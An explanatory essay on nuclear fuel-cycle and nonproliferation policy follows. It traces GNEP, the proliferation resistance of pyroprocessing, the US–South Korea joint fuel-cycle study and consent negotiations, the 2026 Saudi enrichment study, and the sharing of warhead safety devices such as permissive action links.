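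The plan reversed a policy of opposing reprocessing that the United States had adopted after India's 1974 nuclear test. Clay Sell, Bodman's deputy, argued that American restraint had not stopped France, Japan, Russia and Britain from reprocessing, and that the world now had over 200 tonnes of separated civil plutonium. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, replied that at least six other countries had dropped their reprocessing programmes, including Brazil and West Germany. In 1980 an international study forecast that 885 tonnes would be separated by 2000, but the actual total was about 300. Poor economics explains part of the shortfall, so the effect of the American example is uncertain, but the figures are inconsistent with the idea that every other country simply went ahead.

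Lyman also found a contradiction in the plan. If only trustworthy states were going to reprocess, they did not need proliferation-resistant methods, and if the methods worked, there was little reason to deny them to other states. Officials replied privately that the methods were meant to guard against thieves.

The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership (GNEP) dropped its restriction on customers as it sought members. In September 2007 the partners agreed to a statement of principles under which countries that joined "would not give up any rights" to enrichment or reprocessing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Concerns Raised as South Korea Joins GNEP*. The partners did agree not to separate pure plutonium. South Korea joined that December as the nineteenth member while developing pyroprocessing, which it was also studying with American laboratories. An American official treated South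 Korea's signature as a significant guarantee and spoke of "the power of voluntary affirmation".

The remaining promise was also vague, because nobody had agreed what "separated plutonium" meant. Lyman found that the Department of Energy did not apply the term to several mixtures of plutonium with other radioactive elements. Japan did not apply it to a blend of half plutonium and half uranium, and France made a similar claim for a plant whose end product was mixed plutonium and uranium fuel. So each government could support the ban and still keep the process it already preferred. In mid-2006 Areva, the French state-owned nuclear company, announced that it would develop reprocessing plants for export to at least a dozen countries, and one of its officials said that GNEP had improved the prospects.

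Congress heavily cut funding for the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership (GNEP), and in April 2009 the trade press reported that the Department of Energy would end it and continue the research under an older programme, the Advanced Fuel Cycle Initiative. The department never built the burner reactor. The demand that customers forgo fuel plants had lasted about nineteen months, and the reprocessing research continued after the partnership ended.

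### What a mixture of plutonium and other elements protects against

GNEP promised that plutonium mixed with more radioactive elements would be too dangerous to steal or too awkward to use. The IAEA treats material as self-protecting if it gives off at least 1 sievert an hour at one metre. A few hours at that rate would probably kill an unshielded person, so the agency accepts lighter physical security for such material.

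In *Limited Proliferation-Resistance Benefits from Recycling Unseparated Transuranics and Lanthanides*, Kang and von Hippel (2005) calculated the dose from a 1-kilogram metal ball of each of several materials. The first three rows of the table describe material that has been chemically separated from the other radioactive waste. The plutonium and transuranics in rows two and three come from spent fuel that has cooled for 20 years. Cerium-144, in the fourth row, is a waste product that pyroprocessing leaves with the plutonium.

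| Material in the 1 kg ball | Dose rate at one metre (millisieverts an hour) |
|---|---|
| Weapon-grade plutonium | about 0.001 |
| Plutonium from power-reactor fuel | about 0.009 |
| All the transuranics together | about 0.5 |
| Transuranics with cerium-144, on the day the fuel leaves the reactor | about 8,000 |
| IAEA threshold for self-protection | 1,000 |

Leaving the other transuranics in with the plutonium raises the radiation dose about sixtyfold, but it is still some 2,000 times below the threshold. Someone standing a metre away would need almost three months to receive the dose that material at the threshold delivers in an hour. Kang and von Hippel therefore assumed that a weapons programme could separate the plutonium chemically without radiation shielding. They also judged the mixture itself a potential weapon material, since its critical mass (the smallest amount that sustains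 a chain reaction) is only about 1.7 times that of weapon-grade plutonium and well below that of weapon-grade uranium.

Cerium-144 provides a strong barrier, but its half-life is less than ten months. The dose falls below the threshold a little more than two years after the fuel leaves the reactor, and most American spent fuel is much older than that. Europium-154 has a half-life of nearly nine years, but pyroprocessing removes it.

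The radiation barrier is real in one configuration. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory, who developed pyroprocessing, planned to build the reprocessing plant beside the reactor and recycle fuel after only 100 days. They calculated a dose of 4 sieverts an hour from 10 kg of the product. Their estimate doesn't apply to the old fuel that GNEP was supposed to deal with.

The Department of Energy conceded in 2006 that the mixture from its preferred process would not meet the self-protection standard of spent fuel and would need strict safeguards. But Lyman argued that the mixture would make those safeguards less accurate. Inspectors measure plutonium partly by the neutrons it emits, and elements such as curium emit many more, which obscures the plutonium's signal. A more radioactive product is also harder to sample. A feature that made theft slightly harder would thus have weakened the accounting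 meant to reveal diversion by the state.

### The defenders' case

Defenders of fast reactors first argue that the reactors make nuclear waste easier to dispose of. The heat that spent fuel releases over thousands of years limits how much a repository can hold, and most of that heat comes from transuranics. Kang and von Hippel cite an estimate that removing them would let Yucca Mountain, then the planned American repository, take the waste from about five times as much fuel. A 2026 document for the Japan Atomic Energy Commission estimates that recycling through fast reactors would reduce the volume of high-level waste to about a seventh and cut the time its toxicity takes to fall to the level of natural uranium from about 100,000 years to about 300.

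Such figures assume that operators recycle the transuranics until nearly all are gone, which takes many decades of reprocessing. Kang and von Hippel did not dispute the benefit but saw no hurry, because the United States planned to keep its repository open, with the fuel retrievable, for at least a century. A country with less storage space might reasonably decide otherwise.

Defenders also say that a modest barrier is better than none. A state that starts with a mixture needs time and equipment for an extra separation before it has bomb material. Some American officials went further in 2008, telling the Arms Control Association that pyroprocessing wasn't reprocessing, because it did not produce pure plutonium. The barrier does more against thieves than against governments. In the late 1970s congressional auditors reviewed Civex, a process that would have kept the fuel highly radioactive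 at every stage, and found that it would protect against terrorist theft but do little to stop a state. GNEP's favoured mixtures were much less radioactive than Civex's product, so they would have given less protection even against theft.

The Department of Energy also made an economic argument, claiming that recycling plutonium would reduce demand for enriched uranium and so discourage new countries from enriching. Acton replied that the enrichment programmes causing concern, such as Pakistan's and Iran's, were never meant to make money. He found it somewhat more credible that lower demand might reassure countries worried about their fuel supply, but by 2009 suppliers could expand capacity faster than anyone could build reactors.

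The most substantial answer to Acton is that specialists already define proliferation resistance to include a plant's operation, institutions and safeguards as well as its hardware. Formal assessments try to apply this definition. Under the method that the Generation IV forum published in 2006, analysts first specify an adversary, such as a state trying to obtain one bomb's worth of plutonium in secret. They identify where it could obtain material and the steps it would have to take, then estimate the technical difficulty, cost, time, material quality and chance of detection for each route. This lets engineers compare designs early, while changes are still cheap.

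Assessments of proliferation resistance depend on who does them. Areva, which sold reprocessing, devised a method in which a panel of experts assigned scores, and found fuel cycles about equally resistant with and without reprocessing. The Generation IV method, which Acton considered more systematic and transparent, led to the opposite conclusion. He wanted governments to agree on one method and thought the IAEA was the natural leader, but doubted that it could do the job because it never criticises a member's choice of fuel cycle. Proliferation resistance also competes with other aims. The Generation IV road map had one goal on proliferation and two each on economics and sustainability, and weighted all the goals equally. Acton thought that politicians, not technical working groups, should set those weights.

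All of these methods have difficulty with a lawful change of configuration. If a state openly adds a blanket to a burner and keeps the plutonium under safeguards, inspectors can watch the whole process and have no violation to report. Better detection would not solve this. The owner would have to accept a rule against blankets, but GNEP's members had been assured that they kept all their rights.

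### Fast reactors in 2026

India is openly building breeders. Its 500-megawatt prototype at Kalpakkam first sustained a chain reaction on 6 April 2026, 22 years after construction began. The Telegraph India's *India takes second leap towards energy security as Kalpakkam reactor achieves criticality* describes a plutonium core inside a uranium blanket, the standard breeder arrangement. The operator planned to start feeding power to the grid in stages from December, according to DT Next's *BHAVINI seeks transmission line operation ahead of Kalpakkam PFBR launch*. India wants to use the extra fissile material that breeders produce to start a later generation of reactors that run on its abundant thorium.

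India has also kept the reactor outside IAEA safeguards, so inspectors cannot check where the blanket plutonium goes. Gilinsky and Sokolski (2022) argue in *US-Japan Fast Reactor Cooperation Raises Nuclear Security Issues* that India plans to use fast reactors to make bomb material, as France did. Both men are long-standing critics of the technology, and India has a serious energy case for the project. Because India already has nuclear weapons, the danger is that its arsenal will grow (vertical proliferation).

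The United States and Japan are working together on reactor designs with different purposes. The American company TerraPower began building its first Natrium plant in Wyoming in April 2026 (Nuclear News, *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer*, 2026). This 345-megawatt fast reactor will run on uranium enriched to below weapons level, and TerraPower says it will not use plutonium. Japanese planners preferred an output of about 600 megawatts for their demonstration reactor, partly because a reactor of that size could demonstrate the fuel performance and breeding ratio of a commercial plant, according to minutes from METI, the economy ministry. *Conceptual Design for the Pool-Type Sodium-Cooled Fast Reactor*, by Kubo, Goto and colleagues, lists proliferation resistance among the project's goals, alongside less waste and efficient use of resources. Breeding is the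 usual way to use resources efficiently.

Japan and the United States share much of their fast reactor engineering. Under a 2022 agreement, TerraPower receives know-how from Japan's earlier fast reactors, Joyo and Monju, according to World Nuclear News' *US, Japanese firms agree to cooperate on fast reactors*. A year later the partners agreed to explore a common design, a larger Natrium and the safety of metal fuel, according to *Japan and U.S.-based TerraPower expand SFR development partnership* (2023) from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. The Idaho National Laboratory has since tested how metal fuel from an old American experimental breeder behaves in accident conditions, in a joint project described in GovConExec's *US, Japan Conduct First Fast Reactor Fuel Safety Test in Decades*. The results of this safety research will be useful to anyone who runs a fast reactor on that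 fuel, whether to burn plutonium or to breed it.

Japan intends to choose between oxide and metal fuel in the 2026 fiscal year, which ends in March 2027. The choice also affects reprocessing, because the developers of pyroprocessing designed it to make metal fuel.

Gilinsky and Sokolski argue that the Natrium reactor could quickly switch to plutonium fuel and breed enough plutonium for many bombs, roughly half of it purer than the plutonium in American weapons. They base this on the fact that Natrium descends from an earlier General Electric and Hitachi design. The switch would be of little concern in Wyoming, because the operator would need plutonium fuel and the regulator's approval, and the United States already has all the weapon plutonium it could want.

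Exports are a more serious worry, for the reason Acton gave about Canada's reactors. In August, TerraPower (2026) announced a preliminary agreement with South Korea's SK Innovation to develop the country's first commercial Natrium plant, with plans to expand to other countries. The announcement covered engineering, construction and finance. Any limits on fuel and reprocessing would have to come from the two governments, whose nuclear cooperation agreement gives the United States a say over what South Korea does with American-supplied uranium.

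## How did a joint study of spent fuel drift towards plutonium separation?

South Korea, where TerraPower hopes to build, has worked with American government laboratories on pyroprocessing for more than two decades, although in the 1970s the American government tried to keep the country away from plutonium altogether. In 2011 the two governments began a ten-year project that they described as a study of how to deal with spent fuel. Researchers on the project separated plutonium from spent fuel in Idaho and made it into test fuel for fast reactors. The project ended without a conclusion on whether pyroprocessing was worthwhile, yet in October 2026 an American official mentioned the joint work while speaking of cooperation on reprocessing.

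### A weapon programme and a size limit

In 1970 the United States announced that it would withdraw some of its troops from South Korea, then cut their number from 70,000 to 44,000. According to *South Korea's Shifting and Controversial Interest in Spent Fuel Reprocessing* (Kang and Feiveson, 2001), a South Korean government committee reportedly voted soon afterwards to develop nuclear weapons. The government tried to buy a pilot reprocessing plant from France, a research reactor from Canada and a plutonium fuel plant from Belgium. Each attempted purchase also had a civilian explanation. South Korea's 1968 nuclear plan had already included a reprocessing plant, at a time when engineers in many countries expected uranium shortages and a shift to breeder reactors.

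The United States discovered the weapon programme in 1974 and pressed the suppliers and South Korea to cancel the deals. Canada broke off its talks after India tested a bomb that year with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor of the same type. South Korea gave up the French plant in January 1976, and the Belgian talks ended in 1977.

Seoul next asked France for a building in which technicians could examine used fuel inside hot cells (heavily shielded rooms). Washington asked for a limit on the building's size because it feared that South Korea was preparing for a separation plant. But a size limit does not control what people later do in the space. In 1999 the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) set up equipment there to take apart spent fuel for DUPIC, the recycling scheme it was studying with Canada. Kang and Feiveson pointed out that the hot cells and remote-handling equipment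 DUPIC needed could also be used for small-scale reprocessing.

In 1983 KAERI and Canada's reactor company were studying a fuel cycle called TANDEM, which would extract plutonium and uranium together from spent fuel. The American government objected because one more step would have separated the plutonium from the uranium, and the work ended that year.

The weapon programme seems to have ended after the assassination of President Park Chung-hee in 1979, but experiments that broke IAEA rules continued. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s and enriched uranium in 2000, according to the Pulitzer Center's *If It Wanted To, South Korea Could Build Its Own Bomb* (2018). The reason for the experiments is still unclear. Because of this history, American officials worried more about plutonium research in South Korea than they would have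 in a country with a cleaner record.

### The waste exception

American breeder research was losing support in the same years. Congress cancelled a demonstration breeder in 1983 after its estimated cost rose fivefold. The Department of Energy still let Argonne National Laboratory run a small experimental breeder in Idaho and develop pyroprocessing equipment to recycle its fuel.

In 1994 the Clinton administration ended this work as well and closed the reactor, but it let the laboratory use the pyroprocessing equipment to turn the reactor's leftover fuel into a stable form for disposal. *Why joint US-South Korean research on plutonium separation raises nuclear proliferation danger* (von Hippel and Kang, 2022) is partly a first-hand account, because Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, was the White House official responsible for the decisions.

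There was a good reason for the exception. The fuel contained sodium, which reacts violently with water, so the laboratory could not simply store it in a pool. But the exception also led to the first long use of pyroprocessing on real spent fuel. According to Fredrickson and Yoo's 2023 Idaho National Laboratory report, *Engineering Scale Pyroprocessing Activities in the United States*, the reactor had closed about a year before engineers could start recycling its fuel. From 1996 the staff used the equipment to treat waste instead. By 2023 they had treated a little over 5 of the reactor's 25 tonnes of spent fuel.

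The waste programme has also gained a second purpose, converting highly enriched uranium from the old fuel into uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, which some advanced reactors need.

### A new label and a joint study

Argonne resumed its lobbying when George W. Bush became president. According to von Hippel and Kang, it persuaded an energy task force under Vice President Dick Cheney in 2001 that pyroprocessing was "proliferation resistant" because the plutonium it produced was too impure for weapons. On that basis, the government let Argonne and the Idaho laboratory begin joint research with KAERI, which had been developing pyroprocessing since 1997.

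The label soon weakened. *South Korean Reprocessing* (von Hippel, 2010) reported that a task force from several Department of Energy laboratories had found pyroprocessing only a modest improvement over conventional reprocessing, mainly in protecting against thieves and terrorists. In March 2011 an American official went further, saying that the main steps of pyroprocessing had developed so far that "the product is dangerous from a proliferation point of view" and concluding that "pyroprocessing is reprocessing" (Arms Control Association, *Pyroprocessing Is Reprocessing*).

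By then the two governments had agreed to a ten-year joint study of pyroprocessing and other ways of handling spent fuel. Their 1974 nuclear cooperation agreement, due to expire in 2014, required American consent before South Korea altered used American-supplied fuel. Seoul wanted the new agreement to give that consent in advance. In January 2010, after heavy lobbying, Washington accepted a feasibility study instead. The study let American negotiators avoid refusing Seoul's request and let the laboratories keep working.

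### What the Joint Fuel Cycle Study did

The governments settled the terms of the Joint Fuel Cycle Study at the end of 2010 and began work in 2011. They meant it to compare many ways of managing spent fuel. But according to Dalnoki-Veress and Pomper's *Dealing With South Korea's Spent Fuel Challenges Without Pyroprocessing* (2013), South Korea was willing to support work only on pyroprocessing. The study therefore became a programme to develop that one option.

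Some of the omitted options were much cheaper. Von Hippel estimated that storing spent fuel in air-cooled containers called dry casks costs about $100 a kilogram. Japan's estimate for conventional reprocessing was $2,400 a kilogram, and an American laboratory comparison suggested that pyroprocessing could cost considerably more. A study that leaves out these costs cannot show that pyroprocessing is the wrong choice.

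Pyroprocessing has four main steps, and the safeguards risk differs between them. The table is based on Fredrickson and Yoo's description, and its last column shows where the partners could carry out each step with real spent fuel.

| Step | What happens | Where the plutonium ends up | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxide reduction, at about 650°C | Molten lithium chloride helps to turn the ceramic fuel into metal, while caesium and strontium move into the salt | In the metal, mixed with uranium | Idaho and existing Korean laboratories |
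| Electrorefining, at about 500°C | An electric current carries pure uranium to an electrode | In the salt, with the other transuranics | Idaho |
| Recovery from the salt | Chemical reactions draw the transuranics out together with some uranium | In a metal alloy | Idaho |
| Fuel fabrication | Technicians add zirconium and make the alloy into fuel | In new fast reactor fuel | Idaho |

The first step separates no plutonium, so the partners treated information about it as less sensitive than information about electrorefining. KAERI built a facility that could do this step with 20 kilograms of spent fuel at a time. However, the step makes the plutonium easier for workers to separate later, because it removes the caesium that produces most of the gamma radiation in older spent fuel.

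In Idaho the partners processed about 26 kilograms of spent fuel in nine runs. They used the suitable fuel available, which came from two old power reactors and an American fast test reactor. They made the recovered plutonium into small fuel samples, irradiated them in a test reactor and examined the results. Ordinary spent fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so 26 kilograms would contain roughly a quarter of a kilogram, or about a thirtieth of the IAEA's significant quantity. The true amount was higher because the fuel from the fast test reactor contained plutonium when it was new.

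Because of these limits on place and quantity, the study created no stock of plutonium in South Korea. It is much harder to tell how far they limited what Korean scientists learned. The laboratories worked under a technology transfer agreement and published little because of export controls. But American laboratories had published papers on pyroprocessing in earlier decades, and those can't be withdrawn. Fredrickson and Yoo add that current rules would forbid publishing much of what those papers contain, including details of equipment and operating conditions.

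### Consent under the 2015 agreement

The new cooperation agreement took effect in November 2015 and runs until 2035. South Korean negotiators had asked for advance consent to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, and had complained that Japan already had long-term consent for reprocessing. Orta (2026), in *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era*, explains that the Americans worried about the example that granting consent would set. They also worried about a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas promised not to possess enrichment or reprocessing plants. North Korea had repeatedly broken that promise, but Washington wanted to hold it to the text if talks resumed.

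The compromise gave KAERI standing permission for oxide reduction of spent fuel at its existing laboratories but withheld consent to separate plutonium. For everything else, it offered what a State Department official called "a set of pathways toward possible U.S. Government decisions in the future". One was a commission of senior officials from both countries, which could also consider enrichment below 20 per cent. The other was the Joint Fuel Cycle Study, whose results were supposed to cover technical feasibility, cost and the risk of proliferation. Robert Einhorn, the chief American negotiator, had described the position in 2013 as "not now" rather than "no, never".

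The need for American consent depends on the origin of the material, which leaves a gap. Under the earlier agreement, spent fuel from South Korea's two French-built reactors was exempt if it contained no American uranium. The electricity company considered sending some of it to France for reprocessing in the 1990s, but the government decided not to reprocess even this fuel without American consent. The agreement did not require this restraint, which came from South Korea's wider dependence on the United States.

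The commission met in 2016, 2017 and 2018, then stopped meeting as diplomats turned their attention to a dispute over reactor patents between an American company and a South Korean one. The study became the only part of the arrangement still under way.

### A report without a verdict

In September 2021 the study's steering committee approved a joint report by Argonne, the Idaho laboratory and KAERI. Korean newspapers reported that it was favourable and that pyroprocessing was ready for a demonstration plant. According to Kim's *Official Approval of Korea-US Joint Research Report on Spent Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing*, South Korea's science ministry denied this, saying that the report recorded ten years of work, reached no conclusion on feasibility and proposed more research. The ministry promised that a panel of private experts would examine the proposal. South Korea had spent about 670 billion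 won on pyroprocessing and fast reactors between 1997 and 2017.

The government then accepted the report as grounds for continuing, and von Hippel and Kang attacked the decision in January 2022. Using leaked pages, they accused the three laboratories of "deliberate blindness" to the technology's cost and proliferation danger. They wrote that the laboratories had ignored decades of failed attempts to commercialise plutonium fuel and hoped to keep the collaboration going until new governments in both countries would let KAERI build a prototype plant. They also criticised the Biden administration for not seeking an independent review.

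The two critics had opposed reprocessing for years, and von Hippel was defending a policy he had helped to make. Their claim about the laboratories' motives is an inference, but there is no dispute about who wrote the report or that it reached no conclusion.

Seoul mainly repeated that it had decided on nothing beyond further research. Korean officials also maintained that the process could not yield a product suitable for weapons. Hwang Yongsoo, a principal researcher at KAERI, had disagreed in 2018, saying that making a low-yield bomb this way might take time but "it can be done". In the Idaho laboratory's 2023 report, Fredrickson and Yoo did not respond to the critique, but they accepted its premise that pyroprocessing "is clearly a reprocessing technology". They wrote that it produces a smaller volume of waste and is well suited to metal-fuelled fast reactors. They also described it as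 far less mature than conventional reprocessing, and said it spreads nuclear material through salts, metals and residues, making the material difficult for operators to track.

That last problem matters for inspection. Heinonen (2013), in *Safeguards for Pyroprocessing Plants*, noted that the IAEA and the American and Korean laboratories had not yet tested the safeguards they were developing for the process. Ten years later, Fredrickson and Yoo still listed material accounting among the challenges researchers had to solve before pyroprocessing could be used commercially.

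KAERI's reactor plans have also widened. It originally justified pyroprocessing by pairing it with a fast reactor that would burn transuranics. Shanahan, an advocate of nuclear power, writes in the undated post *KAERI Visit of Dr. Yoon Chang* that the institute now also has a breeder-type design and is looking for partners to demonstrate it. Chang, a former deputy director of Argonne who had run its pyroprocessing and fast reactor programme, urged the institute to keep developing reactors that breed. KAERI has built neither design, but its ambitions have moved towards the riskier configuration.

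### The 2025 fact sheet and the 2026 talks

The larger political change came in the autumn of 2025, when President Donald Trump met President Lee Jae Myung in South Korea in October and the two governments published a joint fact sheet on trade and security in November. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026) reports that the United States promised to support the process that "will lead to" civil uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Ten years earlier, the official position was that Washington might one day decide whether to consent. The fact sheet left the existing agreement in force, so South Korea must still obtain consent before it enriches uranium or reprocesses spent fuel.

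In January 2026 Seoul formed a negotiating team that includes KAERI. The team seeks standing approval for reprocessing and low-level enrichment. The first round of talks took place in Seoul in June, and the two sides agreed to set up a way to review progress during the year. Reuters reported that the agenda also included nuclear-powered submarines, which the fact sheet had approved. South Korea's foreign ministry said that enrichment and reprocessing were "purely for civilian and commercial purposes" and that the submarines would need a separate agreement, since the present one forbids any military use.

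On 29 October an American official briefing journalists in Seoul said there were opportunities to work together on enrichment and reprocessing, though many issues remained (Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*). He noted that the two countries had long carried out joint fuel-cycle studies. He did not claim that the studies had shown reprocessing to be safe or economic, but he cited them as a shared history to build on, even though the sponsors of one had said it reached no conclusion.

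A day later a senior South Korean official said that the talks were on hold and that no second round had been scheduled, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026). Park (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*, attributed the slow progress to the complexity of the subject and a dispute over South Korea's treatment of the online retailer Coupang. Ji (2026), in *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, pointed to delays in South Korea's promised investment in the United States. In early December Seoul still hoped to resume the talks, and Lee and Trump were due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December (UA.News' *Seul oczekuje pełnego przywrócenia wymiany danych wywiadowczych z USA*).

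### Saudi Arabia's two-year study

The United States has also made a feasibility study part of its 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia, which the two countries' energy ministers signed in July 2026. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), which examined the text, a two-year Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study will start as soon as the agreement takes effect. After the study, the two governments may agree in writing to enrichment up to 5 per cent. A second study could then lead to enrichment to 20 per cent, by which point most of the work of making weapon-grade uranium is done. The agreement does not allow Saudi Arabia to reprocess spent fuel without American approval, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute.

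Under the study's terms, the two sides will assess whether enrichment makes sense, and will also identify suitable options for it and technologies that American companies could develop or demonstrate in the United States and then deploy in Saudi Arabia. That gives the participants a commercial interest in a favourable answer. The Arms Control Association has urged Congress to ask who will sit on the study group and whether they have conflicts of interest.

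An unfavourable answer might not end the matter either. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia would then be free, after ten years, to enrich by itself or with another foreign partner. If the answer is favourable, one possibility is black-box transfer, in which Americans would build and run the plant. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, even on those terms. Information could still leak, for example when the Saudi regulator needs details of the plant.

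The administration defends the agreement by saying it keeps American companies involved and upholds, in the energy secretary's words, "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation" (U.S. Department of Energy, *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). The day after the signing, however, Trump wrote that "there will be no enrichment of material" (American Nuclear Society, *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal*) and made the deal conditional on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, though the agreement's text contains neither condition.

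The study had not begun by early December 2026. The agreement was due to take effect later that month unless Congress blocked it, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The new Congress could still make the agreement difficult to carry out. If the study starts on schedule, it should finish around the end of 2028.

### How the programme drifted

In South Korea, the people who assessed pyroprocessing were largely the people who would have carried out the next phase. About a tenth of KAERI's 1,100 employees worked on the technology in 2010. Von Hippel complained in 2018 that the joint study had become "a playpen" for its advocates. The advocates' defenders could reply that hardly anyone else had the hot cells and the skills, and that the committee that approved the report included officials from both foreign ministries, an American non-proliferation agency and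 the Korean nuclear regulator. But the committee approved a record of work that was hard for outsiders to check, because the export controls that kept sensitive details from other governments also shielded the laboratories from criticism.

At least one South Korean organisation had a reason to question KAERI's plan that a laboratory funded by research grants does not have. The country's nuclear electricity company would have had to pay for the technology, and in 2010 it refused to support the plan until it saw credible cost estimates. The company did not co-author the 2021 report.

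The study also had no agreed stopping point. Orta's account of its terms lists three questions but no result that would end the programme. A favourable finding would have supported a demonstration plant, and an inconclusive one would have supported more research. Even a discouraging result could have become a reason to improve the process. An agreed maximum cost or a minimum accuracy for material accounting would have given officials a point at which to stop. The 1994 waste exception had the same weakness, because the government tied it to a stock of fuel that the laboratory was not rushing to finish.

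Comparison with other countries added pressure from outside the laboratories. The United States gave way to Japan in the 1970s after Japan's prime minister called reprocessing "a life or death issue", and Japan is still the only country without nuclear weapons that separates plutonium. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2009, South Korea's opposition demanded the same rights, which it called nuclear sovereignty. The Saudi agreement could be the next comparison, because it offers a path to enrichment to a country that has no power reactors and refuses the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stricter inspection rules. South Korea has 26 reactors and has accepted those rules since 2004, so its negotiators can reasonably ask why they should wait longer.

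### Did research or politics drive the change?

A rival explanation is that the research made little difference, and South Korea moved towards reprocessing because of its politics. Much evidence supports this. Local opposition has kept the government from building enough storage for spent fuel, and a reprocessing plant would provide another place to send it. North Korea's weapons have strengthened the case for a latent capability, meaning the ability to make a bomb quickly if the government chose to. Dalnoki-Veress and Pomper also found that work on pyroprocessing in the joint study had effectively stopped during the dispute over the cooperation agreement, so the laboratories could not keep to their own schedule when the governments disagreed.

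The strongest evidence that the research did not persuade Washington is in the 2025 fact sheet, which shows that it made the same promise on enrichment and reprocessing at the same summit. The joint study had covered spent fuel, not enrichment, so if ten years of research had persuaded Washington, reprocessing should have advanced further. Saudi Arabia obtained a path to enrichment without any joint research beforehand. Changes inside the United States also contributed to the shift. American companies now plan to recycle spent fuel commercially, with government support, so Washington can no longer point to its own restraint as an example.

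Politics explains the timing less well in the quieter years. The South Korean government that accepted the 2021 report was hostile to nuclear power, and Hwang estimated in 2018 that nine-tenths of his colleagues at KAERI hated that government, yet the programme continued under it. In the United States the programme survived one cancellation by Congress and another by the White House. The need for storage is also a poor explanation. In 2010 KAERI planned for a plant that could treat 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year by 2025, but the country's reactors would soon discharge about 800 tonnes a year. Dry casks would have dealt with the problem sooner.

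The two explanations fit different parts of the record. Governments decided when to offer or refuse consent, often for reasons unrelated to nuclear fuel. The laboratories kept pyroprocessing available in the meantime and made it the option that South Korea's politicians adopted. Without the joint study, Seoul could still have demanded reprocessing rights in 2025, but it would have had less experience with the process, and an American official would have had no shared research to cite.

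The drift also remains incomplete. KAERI's 2010 schedule included a plant by 2016 that would have separated about 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for more than ten bombs. In 2021 the science ministry still denied that it was preparing even a demonstration. Unlike the limits on the research, the requirement for American consent has so far held. It is backed by South Korea's dependence on American reactor technology and military protection.

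## Can weapon safety devices be shared without improving the weapons?

Joint research on pyroprocessing was hard to contain because the process itself yields plutonium. Devices that stop a nuclear weapon from going off by accident or without permission look easier to share because they don't make the explosion larger. The United States has considered sharing such devices with rivals and allies several times. The main difficulty has been that the best ones are part of the warhead.

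### Locks, sensors and safer explosives

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. No one can arm the weapon without entering a code, which commanders receive only with an order from the national leadership. President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962 for American weapons in allied European countries, where some bombs were already mounted on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than an American sentry.

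An environmental sensing device protects against accidents by preventing a weapon from arming until it detects conditions that occur only in a real launch or drop, such as the long acceleration of a missile. A bomb that falls off a lorry therefore stays unarmed. Insensitive high explosives also protect against accidents. Every warhead uses conventional explosive to start the nuclear reaction, and the older kinds can go off in a fire or a crash. That happened when American bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and the explosions scattered plutonium around the crash sites.

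The first permissive action links (PALs) were fairly simple switches that engineers could add to an existing weapon. But a thief with enough time might bypass a lock on the outside, so designers built later versions deep into the arming system, and some disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Explaining such a lock in detail therefore reveals part of the warhead's design. Insensitive explosives are even harder to separate from the design. They release less energy for their weight, so a country that adopts them has to rework the warhead around them, and its designers may then ask for nuclear tests to check the new design.

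In the safer configuration, the donor shares the idea of a device and the procedures for using it, and the recipient builds its own version. Sharing is riskier if the donor's engineers help fit the device, because they have to discuss the inside of a warhead.

### Why Washington helped some rivals and refused others

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that the choice to share a safety device depends on the device's complexity as well as on politics. Engineers can copy a simple device from a description, but a complex one also requires tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by working together and can't fully write down. Scientists need long contact to pass on that knowledge, and during that contact either side may reveal a design secret. Governments will accept this risk only if the two technical communities already trust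 each other.

Ding tested the theory on four cases in which the United States considered helping another nuclear power.

| Country | What the United States shared | What it withheld | Main reason for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | The idea of PALs and the case for using them | Hardware and detailed designs | The early locks were simple enough to develop from the idea |
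| China, 1990–1999 | Methods of guarding and accounting for nuclear material | PALs and other warhead safety devices | The devices had become complex and trust was weak |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Advice, training and equipment for guarding sites | PALs | Legal limits, and suspicion on both sides |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Technical work on warhead safety and security | Classified warhead designs | The weapons laboratories already had close contacts |

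American officials talked openly about the locks and encouraged the Soviet Union to adopt them, because a Soviet missile fired by a rogue officer would have been as dangerous to Americans as one fired on orders. The Soviet Union later developed its own controls.

By the 1990s the American devices were much harder to describe without revealing how a warhead worked. Chinese weapon scientists asked for help with warhead safety, and the United States refused. The two countries' laboratories began working together in 1994 on protecting nuclear material. That contact could have built trust between the scientists, but it ended in 1999, when the congressional Cox Report accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

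Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists might steal a Pakistani weapon, and they offered help with fences, detectors and training. Pakistani officers worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons, so Pakistan had its own reasons to avoid closer help, and it developed its own controls.

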